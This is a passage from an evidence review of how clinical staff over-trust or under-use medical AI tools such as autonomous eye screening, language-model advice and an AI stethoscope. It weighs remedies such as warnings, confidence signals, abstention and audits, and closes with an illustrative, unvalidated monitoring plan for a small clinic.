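In the first experiment, doctors rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who rated it higher did not follow the labels significantly more than the others. The researchers did not repeat this question in the second experiment.

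The task was artificial in ways that favoured the AI. Doctors had no medical history, and nobody told them whether the system had passed any tests. In practice, a doctor who sees a few dozen patients has good reason to trust a validated classification over her own impressions. The participants also came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession.

Like Qazi and colleagues, the researchers did not compare the AI with a human source. But they had earlier run the same task with members of the public, without describing the classification as AI-based, and found the same pattern. This further supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view that people defer to confident information wherever it comes from.

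### How far do these findings apply to autonomous tests?

The numbers from these experiments do not apply to eye-screening operators, who do not form their own reading of the image as a pathologist does before she changes a correct estimate. Operators' over-trust rate for errors visible only in the retina would presumably be close to 100%, far higher than in any of these experiments, because of how autonomous screening works.

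The findings are more relevant to judgements that staff can make themselves. A medical assistant may know that floaters need an eye doctor's attention but decide against a referral after a negative result, much as doctors in the experiments followed wrong advice despite what they knew. This is plausible but untested. The instructions for an eye-screening system list the symptoms that call for a referral, whereas participants in the experiments had no simple rule to settle the question. The assistant might therefore be less easily swayed, provided she asks about symptoms before running the test.

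Health systems may count on the physician who reviews the report to catch mistakes, but the trained doctors in the Qazi trial missed many errors even with the whole case and reference material available. Most primary care physicians can't check the retinal photograph, and no study has measured how often they catch errors that a patient's history would reveal, such as testing someone who was not eligible.

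Operators' opinions of the AI are a poor substitute for observing what they do. In both the chest X-ray and the drug experiments, doctors' opinions of the AI did not predict whether they followed it. The same may well be true of nurses and medical assistants, so a survey in which 90% of staff say they trust a screening system would not show how many would test a patient with blurred vision.

Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they are among negative screening results.

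| Setting | Share of AI answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT cases, group with flawed advice | 50% (3 of 6) |
| Mammograms, after the first 10 | 30% (12 of 40) |
| Chest X-rays, with advice labelled AI or human | 25% (2 of 8) |
| Skin photographs, members of the public | 17% (2 of 12) |
| Negative results in the 1,000-patient screening example | 0.7% (6 of 868) |

Participants who see a wrong answer every few cases may become suspicious. At the accuracy in the screening example, a practice that tests 150 people a year would have about 130 negative results, about one of them wrong. Even a nurse who could recognise the error would have to stay alert through more than a hundred correct results to catch it. An experiment with errors this rare would need thousands of cases, which may be why nobody has run one.

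## Do staff ignore or abandon correct results?

Staff who trust a screening AI too little can override a correct result, send patients with a negative result to a specialist anyway, bypass the test for some patients, or stop using the device. A clinic could look for all four patterns in its own records, though each can also have causes other than distrust.

| Behaviour | What the records would show | What else could explain it |
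|---|---|---|
| Overriding a correct result | A positive result with no referral, in a patient whose next eye exam finds disease | The patient refused, or already sees a specialist |
| Referring despite a negative result | An eye referral soon after a negative result, with no reason given | Symptoms, or a local rule that everyone sees a specialist |
| Bypassing the test | Eligible patients who came to the clinic but had no exam, counted by operator | A recent eye exam elsewhere, a busy day or an occupied room |
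| Ceasing to use the device | Exams per month falling towards zero | A broken camera, or the departure of the only trained operator |

Overriding is the hardest to detect, because someone has to establish that the result was correct. If staff drop a referral, the patient is also less likely to have the eye exam that would show the referral was needed. To measure overriding properly, researchers need an independent assessment of every patient, whatever staff decided. A study in Nigeria did this, but it used assistive AI.

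### Health workers who followed a third of the advice

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a large language model at two private clinics in Kano between January and May 2025. Twenty-one community health workers, who train for three years, saw 660 patients. The health worker drafted a care plan for each patient, received written feedback from the model and could then revise the plan. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

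The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their test orders for 33%. But the AI suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, and they followed only 34% of them.

The researchers used another language model to judge whether each suggestion would bring the plan closer to the physician's. By that standard, 53% of all suggestions were helpful, compared with 58% of those the health workers followed, so the workers chose only slightly better than chance.

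| Type of suggestion | Followed when it led towards the physician's plan | Followed when it led away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Symptoms and examination findings | 24% | 23% |
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

The health workers were fairly good at telling helpful from unhelpful suggestions about prescriptions and advice, but hardly did so for suggestions about tests. They passed over three-quarters of the suggestions about symptoms and examination findings, most of which were helpful. Acting on these might have meant going back to the patient with more questions, which takes more effort than changing a prescription on the screen.

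Overall, staff ignored 63% of the AI's helpful suggestions. Yet in the exit survey, 17 of 19 said they trusted its advice, and they credited it with helping them provide better care for 95% of patients. The researchers had trained them to treat the feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with, which may partly explain why they ignored so much advice they said they trusted.

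The revisions did little good by most measures. Physicians found an error in 64% of the drafts, and the revised plans were not significantly better. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, but the number of tests that physicians thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. Laboratory results were mixed. Health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but they added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and only one of each was positive. In one case, the AI advised a health worker to start treatment only if a malaria test was positive. The health worker deleted the test but kept the drug, and the test was positive when others ran it.

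Academic physicians who only read the notes saw more improvement. Abaluck and colleagues gave them the records of 59 patients, chosen mainly because the on-site physicians had seen serious problems or large changes in the plans. The academics found errors in 63% of the drafts and about 48% of the revised plans, while the on-site physicians, who had examined the same patients, saw no significant improvement. Whether a health worker seemed right to ignore a suggestion could therefore depend on who reviewed the case.

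The 34% figure doesn't apply to eye screening, where the operator gets one result instead of four suggestions and can't weigh it against her own reading. But the warning about selective use still applies, so if staff in a screening programme act on only some results, a manager shouldn't assume that the ones they reject are incorrect.

### Ignored warnings in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has measured, on a larger scale, how often staff ignore advice. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. A tool called AI Consult checks the officers' notes using a language model from OpenAI.

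The first version, in 2024, worked only when the officer clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that officers used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits, though use rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. Officers decided whether to use it partly by how complex the case seemed, and the researchers warn that overconfident people are prone to underuse a tool they have to ask for. An officer who bypasses the tool this way gets no help with a case they have misjudged as simple.

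Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically. For serious concerns, it shows a red alert that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can leave the plan unchanged. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers who saw the alerts with officers for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them. OpenAI funded the study, and some OpenAI staff were co-authors.

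At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not officers saw the alerts. After Penda sped up the software and began coaching its staff, the share fell to 20% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't.

An alert can go unresolved for reasons other than distrust. Korom and colleagues point out that officers might not have seen or read it, or might have rejected it on purpose. Some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy. In early testing, the advice often came after the officer had explained the plan to the patient, and it was uncomfortable to take the plan back.

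Some of the ignored alerts may also have been wrong. Independent physicians found a clinically meaningful diagnostic error in 46% of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended with a green tick. They found no such error in more than half of the red-alert visits, so the officer may have been right to leave the diagnosis alone in those cases. The physicians often disagreed with one another, so the exact share is uncertain.

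A later randomised trial came closer to measuring under-trust. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2025), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Experts then reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how the officers responded.

| Expert panel's finding | Red alerts (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
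| Advice neutral, unsafe or inappropriate | 82 |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Officer followed it partly | 573 |
| Officer did not follow it | 232 |

Even if the officers ignored all 82 of the poorer alerts, they must also have ignored at least 150 good ones. They therefore ignored between 16% and 25% of the good alerts. This measures how often they overrode good alerts, but it doesn't distinguish officers who disagreed from those who dismissed the alert without reading it.

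The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Officers ignored only 232 alerts, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from officers who had followed the advice fully or partly. At least 289 of those had followed it only partly, which makes partial compliance the most common problem, and one that a count of ignored alerts would have missed. A rough equivalent in eye screening is when staff give a patient the referral letter but add that the result is probably nothing.

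The trial found no clear harm to patients from any of this, but also no clear benefit from the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of other patients, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. The tool used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models probably give better advice, which would make ignoring it more harmful.

### The stethoscope that practices stopped using

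In the UK, general practices largely stopped using an AI stethoscope they had received for free. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the stethoscopes and training, and 109 to continue as usual. The stethoscope records the heart's sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds. Its software then gives a yes or no answer for each of three conditions: a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease. It therefore resembles an eye-screening system more than the language models do, though its users were clinicians who could also listen to the heart themselves.

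The 972 users made 12,725 recordings over a year, an average of about 13 each. *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, Pillay's commentary on the trial, reports that five practices made 34% of the recordings. The other 91 practices therefore averaged fewer than two recordings a week. Pillay also reports that nearly 40% of practices had stopped using the device by the twelfth month. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* gives a figure of 70%, but this includes practices that still used the device infrequently.

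The stethoscope didn't change the overall number of diagnoses, which is unsurprising given how little it was used. Practices that had it diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

The reasons staff gave were mostly practical. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf quotes Kelshiker as saying that the device added steps to routine care and did not connect well with electronic records. Pillay adds that clinicians had to type in the results by hand and sometimes struggled to get a clean signal. Clinicians ranked a connection to the patient record above payment when asked what would most increase use.

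It is less clear that the practices gave up something valuable. Patients examined with the stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis as similar patients in the other practices, and Pillay takes this as proof that the technology works. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, explains why this isn't randomised evidence. Under the TRICORDER protocol, clinicians decided whom to examine, and they presumably chose patients whose hearts already worried them. Matching these patients with similar ones helps only as far as the records show why the clinician used the device. The analysis also covered only about half of the people examined, because the researchers couldn't link the rest to their records.

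Abandoning the stethoscope shows too little trust only if its results were right. The British Heart Foundation reports that two-thirds of the patients it flagged for heart failure turned out not to have the condition. The stethoscope could still be useful for screening, but the case for continuing to use it is weaker than it appears from the 2.33 figure alone.

### Distrust or inconvenience?

Low use alone can't show whether staff doubted the stethoscope's results or just found it a nuisance to use. Their practical complaints suggest it was a nuisance, but people may find it easier to blame the computer system than to tell researchers that they don't believe the results. Inconvenience and doubt can also combine to make staff stop using a test. A doctor might put up with two minutes of typing for a test she believes in, then stop after sending several patients for scans that found nothing.

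One way to separate them is to remove the extra work. Pillay contrasts TRICORDER with EAGLE, a US trial in which software read electrocardiograms that doctors had already ordered and sent an alert through the patient record. The systematic review *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* reports that doctors found a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients with the AI and 1.6% without it. The two trials used different tests and patients, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that doctors will act on AI heart results that reach them without extra effort.

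In Kenya, however, providing advice automatically was not enough on its own to get staff to act on it. AI Consult ran without officers having to ask for it, but at first they left about as many problems unresolved as colleagues who never saw an alert.

The dates of missed tests could help a screening clinic tell whether operators find the test inconvenient or distrust it. Tests missed for convenience should cluster on busy days, or when a colleague needs the room, and affect all kinds of patients. An operator who distrusts the test should use it less after she hears of a false alarm, even on quiet days. A small practice will have too few exams to see either pattern, and would do better to ask the operator on the same day why she skipped each test.

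Staff can also avoid using a test they trust because they dislike its consequences. Some Thai nurses discouraged patients from joining Google's study because they worried about the burden of a referral. Better evidence of the test's accuracy wouldn't have resolved this concern, since patients would still have had to travel just as far to see a specialist.

Tran and colleagues found other motives in their review of eye-screening studies. Staff in three studies worried about legal liability or information security, and health workers in one suspected that commercial interests were behind the technology. In that study, some clinicians also feared that sending fewer referrals would harm their relationships with specialists. Staff with these worries could avoid the AI even if they believed its results.

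### When is distrust reasonable?

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, two in three positive results were false, so an operator who thinks a positive result is probably a false alarm is right. Whether she should act on that belief depends on the consequences of the two possible mistakes.

At that rate, referring everyone with a positive result leads to two unnecessary exams for each case found. Referral is worthwhile if finding a case matters more than twice as much as sparing someone an unnecessary exam. That is nearly always true for a disease that can cause blindness, although the exam is a greater burden on a patient who loses wages and a day to travel.

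For the same reason, routinely referring patients with negative results makes little sense where specialists are scarce. In the example, 6 of the 868 people with a negative result had referable disease, so referring them all would send 144 people without it to a specialist for every case found. If staff referred just one in ten of these patients out of general unease, they would add 87 referrals to the original 132 and on average find less than one extra case. Symptoms, however, give the operator a reason to refer a patient that doesn't depend on doubting the software.

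Staff rarely see the evidence in these proportions, because successes are less visible than mistakes. When a specialist reports that a patient's eyes are fine, the screening clinic learns of a false alarm. When the specialist finds disease and starts treatment, the patient may stay with the eye clinic, and nobody can see the sight loss that treatment prevented.

In a small practice, chance can also make the software look worse than it is. Suppose that one positive result in three is correct and operators hear back about their patients one at a time. About 30% of operators, or (2/3)³, would find that their first three positive results were all false alarms, even though the software was performing normally. They might understandably give up on it, but that would be a mistake.

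In the example, the chance of ten false alarms in a row is under 2%, so a clinic that gets them should suspect that the software is performing worse than expected or that referable disease is much rarer among its patients than the example assumes. Staff also have good reason to doubt the results if they can see that the quality check accepts blurred pictures, as it did in Denmark, or if their patients differ from those in the trials. These doubts are more useful than a general distrust of computers because staff can observe the problem and someone can investigate it.

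### Is scepticism a training problem?

In the opinion piece *Community Health Workers Are Right to Distrust Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, Vota (2026) argues that many community health workers distrust AI because they understand it well. He rejects the idea that better training or a better interface will resolve their doubts. Vota is a co-founder of ICTworks, a website on technology in international development.

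He gives several reasons. Many of these workers are volunteers or receive only small stipends, and using AI tools means collecting more data and dealing with faulty apps. Governments and charities may also use the tools to monitor them. The workers have seen earlier digital projects end when the funding ran out. Developers have rarely tested AI where these workers are based. Of 86 randomised trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023, only four took place in low- and middle-income countries. A correct diagnosis of pneumonia also doesn't help the patient if the health worker has no antibiotic to give.

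Most of these are good reasons to resent a tool or refuse to work with it unpaid, but only the shortage of local trials bears directly on whether its results are right. The health worker without antibiotics could fully believe the diagnosis and still see no point in making it. Similarly, a positive eye screening result is of little use to someone who can't reach a specialist or afford treatment. A health worker who stops offering the test where patients can't get this care may be judging the service fairly, without doubting the AI.

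Vota also describes a study in rural Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, where community health workers trusted AI applications almost unconditionally. Twelve of them said that if an app gave a wrong diagnosis, they would keep rechecking with the same app until it gave the answer they expected. One called the app trustworthy because it was a machine. Vota rightly presents this as a danger, but it also weakens his main claim. If some health workers distrust AI for good reasons and others trust it for bad ones, how much they trust it doesn't reliably show how well they understand it.

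Some evidence supports the opposing view that scepticism reflects poor training. In the studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed, people with experience of digital health tools were more positive about AI, and inexperience was a barrier. Clinical officers in Kenya grew more confident in AI Consult as they used it. Penda's coaching is the strongest evidence, because unresolved alerts fell by about half among the officers who received it. However, Penda was also fixing the software's delays, so coaching can't explain the whole drop. Some of the coaching also aimed to get officers to write their notes during the visit, rather than to change what they believed.

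The two views differ mainly over the quality of the AI's advice. Penda's own team had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound before pressing officers to act on them, so it was reasonable to coach officers who ignored them. In Nigeria, 53% of the AI's suggestions about laboratory tests led away from the physician's plan, so training health workers to accept more of them would have made their test orders worse.

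A programme whose staff distrust its AI should therefore check the results before retraining anyone. If the software is accurate for local patients and the people it refers can get treatment, training is a sensible response and can start with how many false alarms to expect. If nobody has checked, staff have a reason to doubt the results that the programme's managers missed.

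## What helps staff rely on the AI only when it is right?

Researchers have tried warnings, confidence signals, withheld answers, explanations and rules that make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Nearly all of these work by prompting the user to look at the case again, which can help a doctor. An operator can't read the photograph, so a second look helps her only with eligibility, symptoms and image quality. To catch errors in the AI's reading, the clinic needs checks that don't depend on her.

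### Training about errors

A course for operators should cover camera use and four situations in which a correct-looking report can mislead. Trainees could practise on short patient descriptions like these.

| What to teach | Practice case | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Who is ineligible | A man had laser treatment for retinopathy four years ago and says his eyes are fine now | Don't run the test. Arrange an eye exam |
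| What the test does not look for | A woman with a negative result asks if she can cancel her glaucoma check | Tell her to keep the appointment |
| What no result means | One eye is negative, but every photograph of the other fails | Refer, and explain that the test did not work for that eye |
| When symptoms override a negative result | A patient mentions new floaters on the way out | Tell the clinician at once, so the patient gets an urgent eye assessment |

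Trainees also need to know how worrying a missing result is. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a study of a US screening programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives, followed up 799 patients who had ungradable photographs and then a full eye exam within a year. Diagnoses of severe retinopathy, its most advanced form or diabetic swelling at the centre of the retina added up to about 6%. Another 24% had retinopathy of unstated severity. Sight-threatening disease was not much more common than in the programme's other patients. Operators can therefore tell patients that a failed photograph is not a sign of disease, but that someone still has to examine the eye.

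Warning staff that the AI makes mistakes may also help them catch its errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave 175 university students a made-up diagnostic task, deciding whether tissue samples had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about all 10 samples of one type. On the last five of those 10, students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made significantly fewer errors than students who had read nothing about its accuracy. Students who had read that 80% were correct did not differ significantly from either group, so there is only weak evidence for choosing one wording over the other.

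The students who had read nothing about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups, but they followed its mistakes most often. In a later experiment, people who had received a warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

All these participants could compare the colours for themselves, so a warning gave them a reason to look more closely. An operator who hears that the software wrongly flags 9% of healthy patients can't check the result by eye, and may start discounting positive results. A useful warning would name the checks she can make. The course should also tell her that two in three positive results may be false alarms, so that a run of them doesn't surprise her, but only if it explains why she should refer those patients anyway.

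General AI-literacy training does not seem to be enough. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour course, and NEJM Clinician reports that wrong advice still lowered their scores. Technical background may add even less. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues briefed a panel of staff, patients and students at Geneva University Hospitals for up to 20 minutes on how AI models work and how their outputs can be explained. The briefing hardly changed how much information the panel wanted before accepting AI in patient care. The study did not measure reliance, but it gives a clinic little reason to use scarce training time on neural networks. Teaching with practice cases has been proposed and fits the operator's job better, but nobody appears to have tested it with operators.

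### Confidence signals

If a system flags its doubtful answers, users can focus their scrutiny on those. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six.

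As a general reminder, the trial showed doctors in the treatment group ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel. Below it, each recommendation had a numerical rating and a traffic light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models each generated a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average determined the light's colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant all three ratings were 100%.

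The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals made no difference in the three sound cases, the gain in the three flawed ones was about 15 points. That would be roughly half the 28-point loss estimated from the earlier trial, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, so the comparison is loose.

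This is the best evidence for any remedy that leaves the decision with the user, but it has two weaknesses. Every doctor in the treatment group got both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't separate their effects. The researchers also planted the errors, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than one that a model makes on its own, because models can make the same mistakes and the traffic light would then be green.

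A red signal for low confidence is more useful to a doctor, who can reread the case, than to an operator, who can only worry when she sees it beside "not detected". It would help her if the clinic attached a rule to it, such as sending the photographs to a specialist whenever confidence is low. But the software could then send them automatically, so she wouldn't need to see the signal.

### Withholding doubtful answers

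Developers can also have the system give no answer when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention or selective prediction. Simulations of this approach usually assume that when the system gives no answer, people decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states.

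Each clinician treated nine patients, described in writing, who had severe breathing failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of them or none. The clinicians handled three patients alone and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition. Half the clinicians saw every score. For the others, the system hid the wrong scores and showed a message that the model "defers to you". The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI was wrong or withheld its score.

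| | No AI | AI shows its wrong scores | AI withholds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstention removed the extra unneeded treatment but did not reduce the extra missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though everyone in this group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to those conditions and away from the one whose score was hidden.

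Experience with decision support tools may help. Among clinicians who had never used one at work, the rate of missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher with abstention than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

The experiment tested abstention under favorable conditions. The researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong score, and only about 11% of the hidden scores were correct. Real software has to estimate which of its scores are wrong, so it would show some wrong scores and hide more correct ones.

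In eye screening, the equivalent is an exam without a result. Unlike the clinicians, who could fall back on their own judgement, an operator depends on whatever rule the clinic has given her. She too could easily mistake a missing result for good news. Abstention can work well for an operator if the report includes the next step, as iPredict-DR's does with its referral advice, because she then doesn't have to interpret the missing result.

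Frequent abstention might also affect whether people accept the answers they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes abstained. The advice was always appropriate, and the abstentions were random. People who considered themselves expert accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, apparently because weighing every recommendation had tired them. Those who did not consider themselves expert tended to accept less. Most operators would probably not consider themselves expert, so a system that often fails to give a result could make them doubt its other results. But choosing investments for oneself is very different from running a test under instructions, and nobody has repeated the experiment in a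 clinic.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Making people commit to their own view before they see the AI's should stop them from just adopting it. Researchers call this and similar obstacles cognitive forcing. An early experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), compared three forcing designs with ordinary explanations among 199 online participants, and the forcing designs reduced over-trust. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

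Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence (n = 373) in which none of three forcing designs reduced the influence of biased AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Wrong advice still reduced their accuracy by 7%, while correct advice raised it by 3%.

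Whether the doctor or the AI gave an opinion first made little difference to overall scores in a trial with 70 US doctors. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found that doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so most of its advice was worth following, and the trial provides little evidence on whether either order protects doctors from bad advice.

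Going before the AI took the doctors slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. Excluding the six participants who hadn't followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds and made it statistically significant. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) summarises research in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

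Everett and colleagues also found that doctors influenced the AI. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, all three of the doctor's diagnoses reappeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is less useful as a second opinion. An image-reading system that never receives the operator's opinion doesn't have this problem.

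An operator can't interpret the retina herself, but she can record the patient's symptoms and her view of the photographs before the result appears, so that a negative result can't influence how she interprets the patient's answers. The software could even hide the result until she has recorded both. She has to ask about symptoms anyway, so recording them first changes the order of her work more than its length. This is a reasonable adaptation of the idea, but no trial has tested it in screening.

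### Explanations

There is poor evidence that explanations help users check the AI's reasoning. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, 10 clinicians followed explained predictions 86% of the time on average, even when the prediction was wrong. In the skin-photograph experiment by Xu and colleagues, written explanations did the most harm when the AI was wrong.

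More detail can also distract. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), doctors' comments suggested that screens with more detailed information but no recommendation took more mental effort and drew attention away from the patient. A plain recommendation may have left them more time to think about the case.

*AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-trust only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Most operators have no way to check a heat map of the retina, so it is no use to them, but anyone can check the explanation "the photograph is too dark" by looking. Explanations for operators should therefore cover why an exam failed rather than why the software found disease.

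### Checks that don't rely on the operator's judgement

The simplest of these is to stop ineligible patients before the exam. The order form could include questions about age, earlier retinopathy, eye treatment and current symptoms, and block the test if any answer rules it out. It should then offer an eye referral, or the patient may leave with neither a test nor a referral. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* describes a similar rule at an eye hospital in Lausanne, which sent patients with known retinal disease, or with defects of the cornea or lens, to ordinary consultations instead of its IDx-DR programme. That hospital had eye specialists to identify these patients, but in primary care the form would depend on honest and complete answers. None of the eye-screening trials described so far tested such a block.

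The form can also make the safe action easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its errors when correction took extra effort. If referring a patient with floaters after a negative result means phoning the doctor and filling in a separate form, some staff won't do it. A "refer because of symptoms" button beside the result would remove that obstacle, though this too is only a proposal.

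Expert review of a sample of images has worked much better, at least for measuring the software's accuracy. Brant and colleagues had US ophthalmologists grade about 1% of the photographs from 45 Indian sites, without relying on the operators. Among the 3,941 patients with readable photographs, the software detected 97.0% of severe or more advanced retinopathy, with a specificity of 96.4%. It graded the remaining severe cases as moderate, so those patients still qualified for referral. The reviewers saw only the photographs, so they couldn't find disease outside the frame.

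A small practice would learn little from having a specialist recheck a sample of its own negative results. If it had about 130 negatives a year and one was wrong, a specialist who read 20 of them would have a 15% chance of seeing the error. If fifty such practices pooled their samples, the 1,000 images would include seven or eight errors, enough for a doubling of the miss rate to begin to show. Because the samples need to be pooled, these checks are a job for a manufacturer, a health system or a regional programme.

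The reviewers need a common standard. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* found that the share of images rejected as ungradable ranged from 3% to 27% between readers in one urban programme. When a reviewer and the AI disagree, the reviewer may be wrong. For *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, a study of a Chinese screening programme, two ophthalmologists re-examined a random sample of the images on which the software and the original human graders differed. A small local audit could similarly send each disagreement to a second specialist.

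Tracking each operator's no-result rate is worthwhile because programmes and people differ, and it takes very little extra work because the software already counts failed exams. *Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia* reports that both eyes were gradable in only 70.39% of 2,756 patients, and lists photographers' training and their varying willingness to keep trying among the possible reasons. A clinic should therefore record the number of attempts as well as the outcome.

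The rate also depends on who the patients are. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, people with ungradable images had an average age of 72, and 28.4% of those whose first screening failed had ungradable images again at the next one. An operator who sees the clinic's oldest patients will therefore look less skilled than she is. If managers judge staff on this rate alone, operators may also avoid patients who are hard to image, so the rate is more useful as a reason to observe someone's technique than as a target.

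Feedback from specialists could teach staff how far to trust positive results, but reports on individual patients are a poor way to deliver it. The doctors studied by Vinas and colleagues immediately learned each patient's outcome and still came to believe an AI's meaningless labels. A summary would be more informative. It could state, for example, that specialists found referable disease in 11 of the last 30 patients with a positive result, when the clinic expected about 10. The summary should come with the findings of the image audit, because reports on referred patients don't cover disease the software missed. Nobody has tested whether such summaries change what staff do.

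### A specimen plan for one clinic

This plan is an illustration and has not been validated. It assumes a primary care clinic with 150 exams a year, two operators, a tabletop camera and no eye specialist on site.

| When | What the clinic does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Builds an order form that blocks ineligible patients and offers a referral | Proposed. Lausanne applied a similar rule, with specialists present |
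| Day 1, four hours | Trains both operators on the camera until each has photographed 10 people | Tested in the IDx-DR trial, without a comparison group |
| Day 2, one hour | Works through patient descriptions and rehearses giving a positive result | Proposed. General AI-literacy training did not prevent over-trust in doctors |
| First four sessions | Has an experienced person in the room | Used in Australia. The Karlsburg student improved most in the first few days |
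| Every exam | Records symptoms and image quality before the result appears | Indirect. Deciding first had mixed results in people who could do the task alone |
| Every exam without a result | Prints an instruction to refer, and starts the referral automatically | Indirect. Clinicians missed more treatment when an AI withheld its answer |
| Every 30 exams per operator | Counts exams without a result, and observes the operator if there are seven or more | Proposed. Two Karlsburg nurses differed by 15 percentage points |
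| Twice a year | Gives staff a summary of specialists' findings | Proposed. Case-by-case outcomes did not correct doctors' beliefs |
| Once a year | Sends 20 negative exams to a regional audit | Tested in India as a measure of accuracy, not as a way to change staff behaviour |

The threshold of seven assumes that about 10% of exams normally end without a result. At that rate, an operator with ordinary technique would reach seven failures in a batch of 30 exams by chance about once in 40 batches. If two operators share the work equally, the clinic would complete five batches a year and have a false alarm roughly every eight years. A clinic that has older patients or doesn't use eye drops should expect more failures and set a higher threshold.
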